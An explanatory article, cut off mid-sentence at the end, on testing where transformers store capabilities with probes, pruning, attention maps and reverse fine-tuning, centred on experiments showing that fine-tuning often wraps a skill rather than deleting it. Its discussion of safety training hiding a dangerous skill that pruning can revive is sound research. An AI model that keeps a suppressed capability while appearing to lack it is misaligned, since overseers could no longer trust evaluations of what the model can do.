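# Testing where transformers store capabilities with attention analysis, probing, pruning and fine-tuning

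## What it means to say where a capability is stored

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It learns to add numbers or translate French through training, without a programmer writing the rules, so finding out how it does these things requires examining its internals. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. Many of its findings are claims about location, such as that a model keeps a fact in certain neurons, does arithmetic in certain layers, or still has a dangerous skill that safety training has hidden. People act on such localization claims when they edit the neurons or trust that a skill is gone, so it matters what the claims mean and how to check them.

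Much of the evidence about where a model stores a capability comes from four methods. Researchers look at which parts of the input the model draws on (attention maps), train simple classifiers on its activations (linear probes), remove parts of it (pruning), and retrain it on an old task to see how fast it recovers the capability (reverse fine-tuning). In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2024), Jain, Kirk and colleagues applied all four to small models whose capabilities they knew in advance.

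### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in text as a row of tokens. A token is usually a word or a piece of a word, though in a small test model it may be a single letter. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the row of vectors through a stack of layers. A standard layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Each part takes the current vectors, computes something from them, and adds the result back on. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, slightly simplified here, the stream after layer $\ell$ is a sum:

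$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's initial vector, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the vectors added by the attention module and the MLP of layer $k$. The formula omits a rescaling step that real models apply. Localization claims make sense in large part because each component contributes a separate term to this sum, so one can ask what would happen if that term were missing.

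Attention moves information between positions. A module contains several heads working in parallel, and each head has its own learned matrices, with which it computes three further vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at position $t$ with the key at position $t'$ to get a score, then converts the scores for $t$ into weights that sum to one:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

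where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The entry $A_{t,t'}$ is the share that position $t$ takes from position $t'$. The head blends the values in those proportions and, after one more matrix multiplication, adds the blend to the stream at $t$. The table $A$ is the attention map. In a model that writes from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions.

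An MLP works within one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get back to the original size. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an attention head brings information about "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into the stream of the current token, and an MLP then combines the two into a representation of the bridge in San Francisco.

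Weights and activations are easy to confuse, especially when a capability is described as "stored". Weights are the numbers in the model's matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular input, such as the residual stream, the attention map and the neuron values. If a model counts the letter a in a string, the count for that string appears only in the activations, while the weights hold the procedure that produces it. Probes read activations, whereas pruning usually means removing weights or whole neurons.

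Training often has two stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, a language model usually learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset for a narrower purpose, such as making the model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Jain and colleagues use the term "fine-tuning" only for further training at a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), often ten to a thousand times lower than the pretraining average, so their conclusions are about that kind of training.

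### What counts as a capability

In everyday use, a model has a capability if it gives the right answers. Jain and colleagues wanted a definition that could also cover a model which computes the right answer internally and then outputs something else. They split each input $x$ into two parts: $x_i$, which identifies the task, and $x_d$, the data to work on. In "count the a's in *tatbbt*", the instruction is $x_i$ and the string is $x_d$. A capability $C$ comes with a function $f_C$ that gives the correct answer for any data, and with a range of inputs $X_C$, all of which carry the same task identifier. Let $\mathrm{Read}_l(M(x))$ be the output of a linear layer that the researchers train, on pretraining data, to predict the answer from the activations at layer $l$ of a model $M$ with $L$ layers. The model possesses the capability if

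$$\forall x \in X_C,\ \exists\, l \le L:\quad \mathrm{Read}_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d)$$

The formula means that, over the stated range of inputs, some layer has a linear readout equal to the correct function. The readout is kept linear so that it can do little more than weight numbers and add them. If it still recovers the count, the model has presumably done most of the counting already. Read strictly, the formula lets the layer differ from one input to the next. The more natural reading is that the same layer works for every input. This fits the experiments of Jain and colleagues, who train a readout at each layer and report its accuracy over a whole test set.

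Their example of an 8-bit adder shows why the range $X_C$ matters. An 8-bit adder is a circuit that stores numbers as eight binary digits, so the largest it can hold is 255. Given 20 and 30, it returns 50. Given 200 and 100, it cannot hold the true sum, 300, and a circuit that drops the overflowing digit returns 44, which is a valid 8-bit number but the wrong answer. The circuit can add for sums up to 255, but whether it can add has no answer without a range. The same is true of whether a language model can recognise sentiment if it succeeds on a passage in English and fails in another language. A localization claim also needs a range, since a component that is entirely responsible for a capability on one range of inputs may contribute nothing on another.

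Jain and colleagues call their definition idealized and don't expect every capability of a pretrained model to fit it, though they consider it fairly representative of the simple tasks they built. It combines two conceptions of capability that *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes. The first is correct behaviour over a domain, written $f|_A \approx g$ (on inputs from $A$, the model $f$ approximates the desired function $g$). The second is a computation inside the network, whether or not the network ever uses it. Jain and colleagues take the domain from the first and the internal computation from the second. *Foundational Challenges* also describes a third conception, borrowed from psychometrics, which treats capabilities as statistical factors that explain why some models score higher than others across many tests. Capabilities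 in this sense have no location within any single model.

The definition requires that a readout can recover the answer, but not that the model uses it.

### Four claims in one word

The claim that a model "stores the count in layer 4" could mean that a probe can decode the count from the activations at layer 4. It could mean that the model uses the count there, so that changing it would change the output. It could mean that the model can't count without layer 4. Or it could mean that the ability to count would remain in layer 4 after further training. Each of these can be true while others are false.

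A linear probe is a linear readout trained on the activations of a frozen model to test whether information is decodable from them. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but later layers may not use it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer, which processes image patches the way a language model processes tokens. They trained it to count black squares and rectangles, and it reached 100% accuracy. In the final layers, a probe on the patches containing objects could recover the total count more than 90% of the time. Yet the model's answer stayed the same when they used activation patching to copy those patches' activations from one image into the model's run on another. In the middle layers, probes on object patches recovered the count only weakly, but patching a single object that appeared in both images could change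 the answer from 1 to 2. These results come from one trained model and 20 pairs of images, so they show that decodability and causal effect can occur separately, but tell us little about how often they do.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence from a language model. The team took a probe that predicts whether Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct will answer "True" or "False" about a factual statement, then broke the model's activations into many small components and removed some of them. Removing components that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing components that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when the team chose the components on one half of the data and tested them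 on the other half. The separation therefore looks real in this model, but less sharp than the first figures suggest.

Showing that a model uses information at a particular location requires an intervention, either patching the activations or ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's contribution and observing the output. Attention maps can only suggest hypotheses about use, because they show which positions a head draws from, and later layers may ignore what the head retrieves. Even good evidence of use is a limited guide to where to edit a model. Causal tracing, a related intervention, identifies the layers whose activations most affect whether a model recalls a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that the success of an edit to a fact is essentially unrelated to where causal tracing locates that fact.

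Researchers can test whether a capability fails without a certain part of a model by ablation or by pruning, its permanent form, which sets chosen weights, neurons or heads to zero. Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, ranked the parameters of three language models by their importance for computer code, then zeroed those in the top 0.5% that were not equally important for general text. Scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, fell to zero in all three models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had scored 62.8% before the change, and it still scored 59.8% in a control that zeroed an equal number of other parameters of similar size, so the amount of damage alone does not explain the loss. But zeroing the code parameters also cut the model's score on school mathematics from 81.5% to 18.0%, against 74.5% for the control. Code generation depends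 on these parameters, but other abilities do too, so "the place where coding is stored" would be a poor description of them.

Even if removing a component changes nothing, the model may still have been using it. Barez and colleagues point out that transformers often hold the same information in several places, so another route can take over.

Reverse fine-tuning tests whether a skill survived retraining. If the retrained model regains the skill much faster than a comparison model can learn it, the skill was probably still there. Jain and colleagues also use pruning to test for survival, by showing that deleting a few neurons brings lost behaviour back. But survival is a claim about the whole model, not about specific components. Barez and colleagues describe cases in which an algorithm persists through training while the components that carry it change. Kum and colleagues compressed their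 models or adapted them with a lightweight form of fine-tuning, then searched again for the important parameters and found a partly different set. Zeroing the original set still destroyed coding ability in almost every condition. The adaptation used only 500 training examples, so this is weak evidence about heavier retraining.

### When the output fails and the capability remains

Wrong answers are poor evidence that a model has lost a capability. For example, a model that counts the letter a might be fine-tuned to count the letter b on strings that always contain exactly one more b than a. The model could learn to count b from scratch, but it could also keep counting a and add one, which is a much smaller change and gets every fine-tuning example right.

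When the old skill is tested on a string with three a's and four b's, a model that has taken the shortcut answers 4 instead of 3. Its answer is one too high on every such string, so its accuracy at counting a's is zero. A model that had truly lost the count of a's and learned to count b's would also answer 4. The two models give the same outputs on these strings, yet the first still computes the correct number of a's on every run, one small step before the end. A string with three a's and seven b's would distinguish them, because the first model would answer 4 and the second 7, but we know to try that string only because the task is so simple.

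*Foundational Challenges* notes that a low score on a benchmark, a standard test developers use to compare models, cannot show whether a model lacks a capability or has it and fails to apply it, perhaps because safety fine-tuning has suppressed it. Researchers can also mistake a newly learned skill for a hidden one. When a little fine-tuning or a careful prompt produces a skill, the model may already have had it or may have just learned it. Reverse fine-tuning therefore needs a comparison model to help distinguish the two.

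Jain and colleagues describe three ways fine-tuning might affect an unwanted capability. The model might learn a minimal transformation of the capability, such as negating its output. Fine-tuning might instead delete the capability, or it might amplify the use of another relevant capability so that the unwanted one goes unused.

In the first possibility, fine-tuning leaves $f_C$ unchanged and learns a further function $g$ on top, so that the model outputs $g(f_C(x_d))$. In the counting example, $f_C$ counts a and $g$ adds one. If this combination gives correct outputs across the whole fine-tuning task, and not just on the examples in the dataset, Jain and colleagues call the old capability strongly relevant to the new task; otherwise it is weakly relevant. Counting a is weakly relevant to counting b, because adding one gives the wrong answer whenever the count of b is not one more than the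 count of a. In their example from ordinary text, recognising sentiment is strongly relevant to continuing a film review with the same sentiment, whereas spotting negative words is weakly relevant, because a positive review can begin "definitely not bad". For weakly relevant capabilities, they could often trace $g$ to specific neurons or layers in the second half of the model, and in those cases they call $g$ a wrapper. If removing the wrapper, or training the model to forget it, makes the model good at its pretraining task again, they call this a revival of the capability.

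Overall, they found that fine-tuning rarely deletes capabilities. Their models mostly learned a wrapper when a capability was weakly relevant, and used the capability more when it was strongly relevant. Evidence that the old skill survives doesn't show whether a model learned a wrapper or shifted to another capability, because it can still count a's in both cases. Telling them apart requires strings in which the number of b's is not one more than the number of a's. A model that learned to count b's in pretraining and now does so more will get these right, but one that adds one to its count of a's will not.

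## Small test models whose capabilities are known in advance

To distinguish a shortcut from a real skill, researchers need to know which input strings to test. This is hard with a large language model because nobody has a full list of what it learned in pretraining. Jain and colleagues therefore worked mainly with small models that they set up themselves. They knew the exact program in one model's weights, and they knew which tasks another was trained on and how often. For the most realistic model, they knew only that its training data included a certain kind of story.

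### A counting program compiled into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) introduced Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a working transformer without any training. They built it so that researchers could try their tools on a model whose mechanism they already understood. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation that works on each position separately becomes an MLP, and one that moves information between positions becomes an attention head.

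The main program of Jain and colleagues counts the a's in a string. With simpler variable names, it reads:

```
is_a   = (tokens == "a")
pick   = select(is_a, indices, ==)
count  = selector_width(pick)
self   = select(indices, indices, ==)
output = aggregate(self, count)
```

The first line, which an MLP carries out, checks whether each token is an *a*. For the string *babcab*, with its positions numbered from 0 to 5, this gives 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0.

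The second line builds a selector, a table of yes/no values that becomes the pattern of an attention head. Each row stands for a position that attends, and each column for a position it could attend to. Row $i$ has a yes wherever `is_a` equals $i$. Since `is_a` is always 0 or 1, row 1 selects the two a's, row 0 the four other letters, and the remaining rows nothing. This is an unusual way to write a counter, but it means the number of a's will appear at position 1, the second letter of the string.

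The third line counts the yeses in each row. An attention head can't do this directly, because its weights always sum to one, so it computes averages and not totals. Tracr's solution relies on an extra token at the start of every input. The head divides its attention equally between this start token and the $w$ selected letters, and it reads a value of 1 from the start token and 0 from the letters. Its output $x$ is therefore the start token's share, from which the next MLP can recover $w$:

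$$x = \frac{1}{1+w} \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{1}{x} - 1$$

In *babcab*, row 1 selects two letters, so $x$ is 1/3 and $w$ is 2. In the last two lines, each position attends only to itself and copies its count to the output.

The compiled model has three blocks, each with one attention head and a two-layer MLP. It has no normalization layers, the rescaling steps that most transformers include. Tracr reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, so anyone with the program can identify which dimensions hold `is_a` or the count.

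### Strings from a grammar

A compiled model has never learned anything, so it can't show how pretraining affects what happens in fine-tuning. To study this, Jain and colleagues trained a transformer of about 3 million parameters, with six blocks, six heads per block and a residual stream 192 numbers wide. Its text came from a probabilistic context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for replacing symbols with other symbols, with a probability for each choice. Here is a tiny grammar invented for illustration:

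- S becomes A B, or B A
- A becomes *a*, or *aa*
- B becomes *b*, or *bc*

Each option has probability 1/2. We start with S and keep replacing capital letters until none remain. If S becomes A B, A becomes *aa* and B becomes *bc*, the result is *aabc*, which has probability 1/8 because it took three choices. "Context-free" means that the options for a symbol don't depend on its neighbours. The grammar in the experiments has more levels of rules and produces long strings of a's, b's and c's. The team cut random stretches of 250 tokens from these strings.

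Each training example consists of a request, a string and an answer, in that order. One request, for example, is to count the a's in the last 40 positions. Jain and colleagues trained the model on five tasks in equal proportion: counting a letter, counting a pair such as *aa*, finding the sixth occurrence of a letter, finding the sixth occurrence of a pair, and naming the letter at a given position. They used next-token prediction for up to 200,000 steps, then fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps on a single request, such as counting b's.

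This model learned its own procedure for counting during training, so the team had to investigate how it reached its answers. They knew the correct answer for every string and could measure the model's skill before fine-tuning.

### Stories with and without twists

Jain and colleagues used children's stories for a more realistic test. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. Each request included three random words from a list of about 1,500 and a random selection of features, such as dialogue, a bad ending or a plot twist. Without these additions, the two models wrote very similar stories. A variant of the dataset, TinyStories-Instruct, places instructions about features, words, a sentence or a summary before each story, so a model trained on it learns to write stories from instructions.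 Eldan and Li found that models with fewer than 10 million parameters could learn to write fluent stories from this kind of data.

Jain and colleagues trained a 12-layer model with 91 million parameters, then tried to stop it from writing twists. In the simplest method, "filtering", they continued training on stories without twists. In "mix and match", they also replaced the label for another feature, foreshadowing, with the label for a twist. In "randomisation", they added a request for a twist to stories that had none, to train the model to ignore the request. For comparison, they pretrained a control model on data with no twist stories.

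### A shortcut hidden in the training data

In the counting experiments, the team controlled whether fine-tuning data allowed a shortcut. Write $n_a$ and $n_b$ for the numbers of a's and b's in a string. In fully correlated data, every string satisfies

$$n_b = n_a + 1$$

The shortcut of counting a's and adding 1 is then always right, but it fails as soon as the link between the two counts breaks:

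| String | a's | b's | Count a's, add 1 | Count b's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *babcab* | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| *bbabcb* | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Researchers call a link like this a spurious correlation, because it holds in the training data but isn't part of the task. Jain and colleagues varied the share of fine-tuning strings with the link, then tested each model on one set where every string had the link and another where none did. For the grammar model, they created the link by adding b's to the strings. When 80% of the training strings have the link, the shortcut gets most of them right, but its errors on the other 20% push the model towards counting b's instead.

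A score near 100% on the test set with the link and near 0% on the one without it is good evidence that the model learned the shortcut "count a's, add 1", or something equivalent. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on every string without the link, whereas guessing would sometimes give the right one.

### Controlling what the model already knows

When the new task is to count b's, the ability to count a's is weakly relevant and the ability to count b's is strongly relevant. To control whether the grammar model had the strongly relevant ability, Jain and colleagues varied how often pretraining examples required it. In the three main settings, 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the counting examples required counting b's, a share they call the sampling prior. Counting was one of five equally common tasks, so these examples made up 0.02%, 2% or 6% of all pretraining examples.

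After 200,000 steps, the models with priors of 10% and 30% both counted b's with 99.9% accuracy, while the model with the 0.1% prior reached 27.1%. All three counted a's almost perfectly. When pretraining lasted only 50,000 steps, the model with the 10% prior counted b's with 15.8% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for the model with the 30% prior. The prior is therefore only a proxy for whether a model has a strongly relevant capability, which also depends on how long the model trained.

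The team also varied the learning rate in fine-tuning. For the grammar model they used 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.000001, which are a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the peak rate in pretraining. For the compiled model the rates ranged from 0.1 to 0.0001. The two sets aren't comparable, because the team used a different optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights) for each model.

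### What the models did after fine-tuning

The compiled model began as a perfect counter of a's. Its accuracy at counting b's after fine-tuning depended heavily on the training strings:

| Learning rate | Training strings with the link | Accuracy on tests with the link | Accuracy on tests without the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.01 | 80% | 99.6% | 97.0% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 98.5% | 39.3% |
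| 0.01 | All | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.001 | None | 1.2% | 27.2% |
| 0.001 | All | 94.3% | 2.2% |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the model learned to count b's when no training string had the link. When every string had the link, it scored 98.3% on tests with the link and 0.2% on tests without it, as we'd expect if it used the shortcut. Breaking the link in 20% of the training strings prevented this, but breaking it in 10% did not.

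At 0.001, the model could no longer learn to count b's properly but still learned the shortcut. This makes sense if the shortcut needs a smaller change to the compiled program than counting a different letter does.

The model that learned the shortcut at 0.01 also seemed to have lost its original ability to count a's. On tests without the link, its answer matched the number of a's only 4.2% of the time, but pruning later showed that the ability had survived.

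The results for the grammar model show how much an existing skill matters. These are its accuracies at counting b's on tests without the link, after 200,000 steps of pretraining and 10,000 steps of fine-tuning at a rate of 0.00001:

| Share of counting requests for b | Before fine-tuning | No training strings with the link | 80% with the link | All with the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27.1% | 99.8% | 85.7% | 0% |
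| 10% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 19.6% |

When 80% of the training strings had the link, the models that could already count b's kept doing so. The model with the 0.1% prior did worse. The gap was far larger at the lowest learning rate, where it scored 8.9% and the model with the 30% prior scored 99.9%. Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning tends to use a relevant skill if the model already has one.

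In the last column, where every training string had the link, two models that could count b's almost perfectly before fine-tuning mostly stopped doing so, even though their existing skill already gave the right answers. Accuracy fell less at the lowest learning rate, but it still dropped to 30.5% with the 10% prior and 73.9% with the 30% prior. A strongly relevant capability therefore protects against the shortcut only when at least some training strings lack the link.

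The models' accuracy at counting a's is harder to interpret. After fine-tuning on strings without the link, again at 0.00001, it fell to 10.2% in the model with the 0.1% prior but stayed at 97.5% in the one with the 30% prior. The first model may have lost the skill, or it may have learned to count b's whatever the request says, since every request in fine-tuning asked for b's. Both would produce wrong answers, so the model's outputs alone can't show which happened.

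A classifier still found twists in 44% of the story model's stories after filtering at the higher learning rate, and in 69% at the lower one. This is unsurprising, since filtering never trains the model to do anything else when someone asks for a twist. Mix and match brought the figures to 31% and 50%. Only randomisation reduced them to 12%, the same as for the control model that had never seen a twist story. These results only weakly support Jain and colleagues' description of most of their methods as bringing the share of twists close to zero. The samples may also have been as small as 16 stories, since every percentage here matches a whole number out of 16.

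### Where the test beds are unrealistic

The compiled model is the best understood of the three and the least like a real language model. Most of its weights are zero, which made fine-tuning unstable, especially with the adaptive optimizers that are standard for transformers. Jain and colleagues had to add a little random noise to the weights and switch to a simpler optimizer, stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Even then, the learning rate had erratic effects. They also compiled a model to find the fifth-largest letter in a string and fine-tuned it to find a letter of a different rank. With uncorrelated data, its accuracy on the new task was 99.3% at a learning rate of 0.1, 52.6% at 0.01, 28.5% at 0.001 and 91.1% at 0.0001. The counting model did not recover at the lowest rate, so we can't assume that a small rate has the same effect on every compiled program. The published results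 repeat one row of counting scores under two different settings, probably because of a copying error, but none of the figures above come from that row.

Lindner and colleagues warn that tools may succeed on compiled models only because each variable has its own separate dimensions. They recommend treating such tests as a minimum requirement. A tool that fails on a compiled model has a serious problem, but one that passes may still fail on a trained model.

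Their attempt to make compiled models more realistic shows that the known answer can easily be lost. They trained a compression step to fit a sorting program into a smaller residual stream while matching the original model's output at every layer. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. It had apparently started to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the original used a separate dimension for each possible position. Fine-tuning raises the same problem because it changes the weights, so the program describes only the model before fine-tuning.

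The grammar model has ordinary trained weights, but it handles only three letters and five tasks. Each task is explicitly requested and has one correct answer. In a large language model, skills overlap and prompts rarely specify which one is needed, so it is harder to tell which capability is relevant to a new task, and harder still to tell how often it was used in pretraining.

With stories, even the correct answer is uncertain. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to recognise twists, and it agreed with the dataset's labels on 92% of held-out test stories. But the labels in TinyStories record what GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 was asked to write, which may differ from what it wrote. In one story labelled as having a twist, a gust of wind blows an elderly train engine off the tracks, and readers would disagree about whether that is a twist. The classifier also found twists in 12% of the control model's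 stories, but its 8% error rate could account for much of that.

### Newer models with known structure

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, describes interchange intervention training as an alternative to compiling. Researchers choose a program and decide which part of a network should hold each of its variables. During training, they run the network on one input, replace the activations of one of these parts with those from a run on another input, and train the network to respond as the program would if the matching variable were changed in the same way. This produces a conventionally trained network with a mechanism the researchers chose. It addresses the unnatural weights of Tracr models, though the programs can still be very simple.

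*Sparse Transformer* (2026) addresses the lack of natural language with 35 models trained on ordinary text. In each pass, exactly $K$ neurons of an MLP are active, so the MLP's output is a sum of $K$ known vectors. Researchers can therefore check whether a tool meant to break activations into meaningful pieces finds the right ones. The release also includes checkpoints from every tenth of training, which researchers can use to follow how those pieces form. But knowing which neurons are active doesn't establish what the model can do. No one wrote a program for these models or specified their capabilities beforehand, so they can't replace the counter as a test of whether fine-tuning has hidden a skill or deleted it.

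## Reading attention maps

Researchers often look at a transformer's attention maps first, because plotting them needs no extra training and the result looks like an explanation. But a map shows only which positions a head draws from. If a model counts a's and one of its heads attends to every *a* in the string, the map alone doesn't show that the head does the counting.

### Computing one row of a map

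A head computes its weights from queries and keys, then uses the weights to blend the values. Written out for a single position $t$, the two steps are:

$$A_{t,t'} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_{t'}/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_s \exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})} \qquad\qquad o_t = W_O \sum_{t'} A_{t,t'}\, v_{t'}$$

Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the dimension of a query or key. The sums run over every position that $t$ can attend to. The matrix $W_O$ converts the weighted sum of values into $o_t$, the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. The map shows $A$ but not $v$ or $W_O$.

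Take the string *bacb* and the row for its last letter. Suppose that each query and key contains four numbers, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 2, and that the last letter's query has these (invented) dot products with the four keys:

| Letter | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| *a* | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.76 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
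| *c* | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| *b* | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

The weight column is one row of the attention map. The *a* would stand out on a heatmap, but its value vector is so short that the first *b* contributes more than twice as much to the blend.

A letter with a short value vector can still affect the head's output, because the attention weights must sum to one. If the head couldn't attend to the *a*, the weight on the first *b* would rise from 0.10 to 0.42, and that *b*'s contribution would grow in proportion. The *a* therefore affects the output here mainly by reducing the weights on the other letters.

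Even a large contribution may have no effect on the answer, since later layers can leave it unused or cancel it out. It is also hard to tell what information the head copied. In the first layer, the vector at the *a* encodes only that letter and its position. By the second layer, earlier heads may have added information from the rest of the string, so a head that attends to the *a* may be copying that information instead of the letter.

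### Maps of the compiled counter

We know what the attention map of a compiled counter should look like before fine-tuning. In the middle of its three blocks (block 1, counting from 0), the second position attends to the start token and to every *a* in the string. This includes any *a* that comes later, because the model can attend in both directions. As in the example above, the *a*'s matter only because they reduce the attention on another token. Here that token is the start token, and its share of the attention gives the count.

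Jain and colleagues compared this map with those of models they had fine-tuned to count b's. The accuracies below come from test strings without the link between the two counts:

| Learning rate | Training strings with the link | Attention in block 1 | Accuracy at counting a's | Accuracy at counting b's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | None | On a's | 25.7% | 27.2% |
| 0.01 | None | Mainly on b's, but also on a's | 0% | 98.8% |
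| 0.1 | None | Original pattern distorted | 0% | 100% |
| 0.01 | All | On a's, with almost none on b's | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | All | On a's | 35.8% | 0.7% |

The maps are most informative for models trained only on strings with the link. The one trained at a learning rate of 0.01 gives b's almost no attention, so almost no information about them can pass through this head. With only one head per block, the model has few other ways to count b's. This supports the conclusion from its test scores that it learned to count a's and add one. In models trained on a mixture of strings, attention to b's shrank as the share of strings with the link grew.

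The maps are harder to interpret when no training string had the link. At 0.001 the head still attends to a's, which suggests the counter is intact, but the model gets the number of a's right only about a quarter of the time, so something has changed that the map doesn't show.

At 0.01 the model counts b's almost perfectly while still giving some attention to a's. Jain and colleagues infer that it probably still has the ability to count a's. They also plotted the neurons in the block's MLP and found that some still responded to *a*. Both observations fit their conclusion, but they would also fit a leftover signal that no later step uses. If the head split its attention equally between the start token, the a's and the b's, and nothing else had changed, the model would output the total number of a's and b's. Since it outputs only the number of b's, it must either give a's less weight or treat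 them differently in a later step, and the map wouldn't show the latter.

The other compiled model finds the fifth-largest letter in a string, where *a* counts as the largest. Block 0 sorts the letters. Each letter attends to the letters that come before it in the alphabet, and the model counts them. In the string *bdafhmxpqn*, the letter *h* attends to *a*, *b*, *d* and *f*, so its count is four and it is in fifth place. In block 2, the head attends to the letter with a count of four and copies it to the output.

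When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned this model to find a letter of a different rank at a learning rate of 0.0001, the sorting pattern remained, the readout moved to a different letter, and the model did well on the new task, as we'd expect if it reused its old ability to sort. At higher rates the sorting pattern became distorted, and Jain and colleagues attribute poor performance to this distortion. That explanation fits the low accuracies at 0.01 and 0.001, but at 0.1 the model was almost always right even though the pattern was also distorted. The model may have found another way to do the task, or the distortion may have left the information it needed intact.

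The counter lost its accuracy even though its attention pattern stayed intact, and the letter-ranking model did the new task almost perfectly after losing its pattern. We therefore can't tell what a model can do from its attention map alone, whether the map is intact or distorted.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had already argued about whether attention weights explain a model's answers. Sarthak Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the common assumption that the words with the most attention are responsible for the output. (Samyak Jain, who led the fine-tuning experiments, is a different researcher.) They mostly used bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and keep a running summary, or hidden state, at each word. A single attention layer combines the hidden states and passes the result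 straight to the output. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge notes, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's input, and how much the output changes when the word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the datasets, attention's average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with the effect of removing a word.

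In simpler models that processed each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients was much higher, at 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTMs had lower correlations because each hidden state can contain information from the whole text, so a weight on one hidden state isn't a weight on one word alone. The same problem arises in transformers after the first layer. Gradients are also an imperfect measure of importance, and many irrelevant words could add noise to the rankings. But noise alone would not explain why the gradient and missing-word measures generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

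Their second set of experiments changed the attention weights and kept the hidden states fixed. They began by shuffling the weights 100 times for each text. The output often barely moved, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. Then they searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but gave nearly the same output. For a single alternative, the search was:

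$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde\alpha),\, \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\alpha$ is the original set of weights, $\tilde\alpha$ is the alternative set, and $\hat{y}$ is the model's predicted probabilities. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different the two sets of weights are and has a maximum of about 0.69. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities. Jain and Wallace allowed a TVD of up to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering.

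Many texts had alternative attention weights that differed from the originals by nearly the maximum amount but barely changed the prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", which looks like a sensible explanation. An alternative highlighted "was" instead, and the model still gave the review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. The main exception was recognising diabetes in discharge notes, where a few words strongly indicate the disease and moving attention away from them did change a positive prediction.

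Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. A trained part of the model computes the weights, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them by hand, separately for each text, so no actual model had to produce the alternatives. The search also had a lot of freedom, since reviews in one of the film datasets average 179 tokens and the output is a single number. Finding a second explanation for an answer also doesn't prove that the first was wrong.

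They proposed several tests of their own, again on LSTMs. The simplest was to train a model with uniform attention, which gives every hidden state the same weight. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) by less than 0.01. Attention made little difference to these tasks, so it is unsurprising that changing it did not affect the output. On a diabetes dataset, uniform attention lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

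They also trained the standard model with eight random seeds to see how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. It varied surprisingly little for short film reviews but a lot for discharge notes of patients without diabetes, so the large differences that Jain and Wallace found for those notes are less impressive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a complete second model to match the first model's predictions while attending differently. For each text, its loss was:

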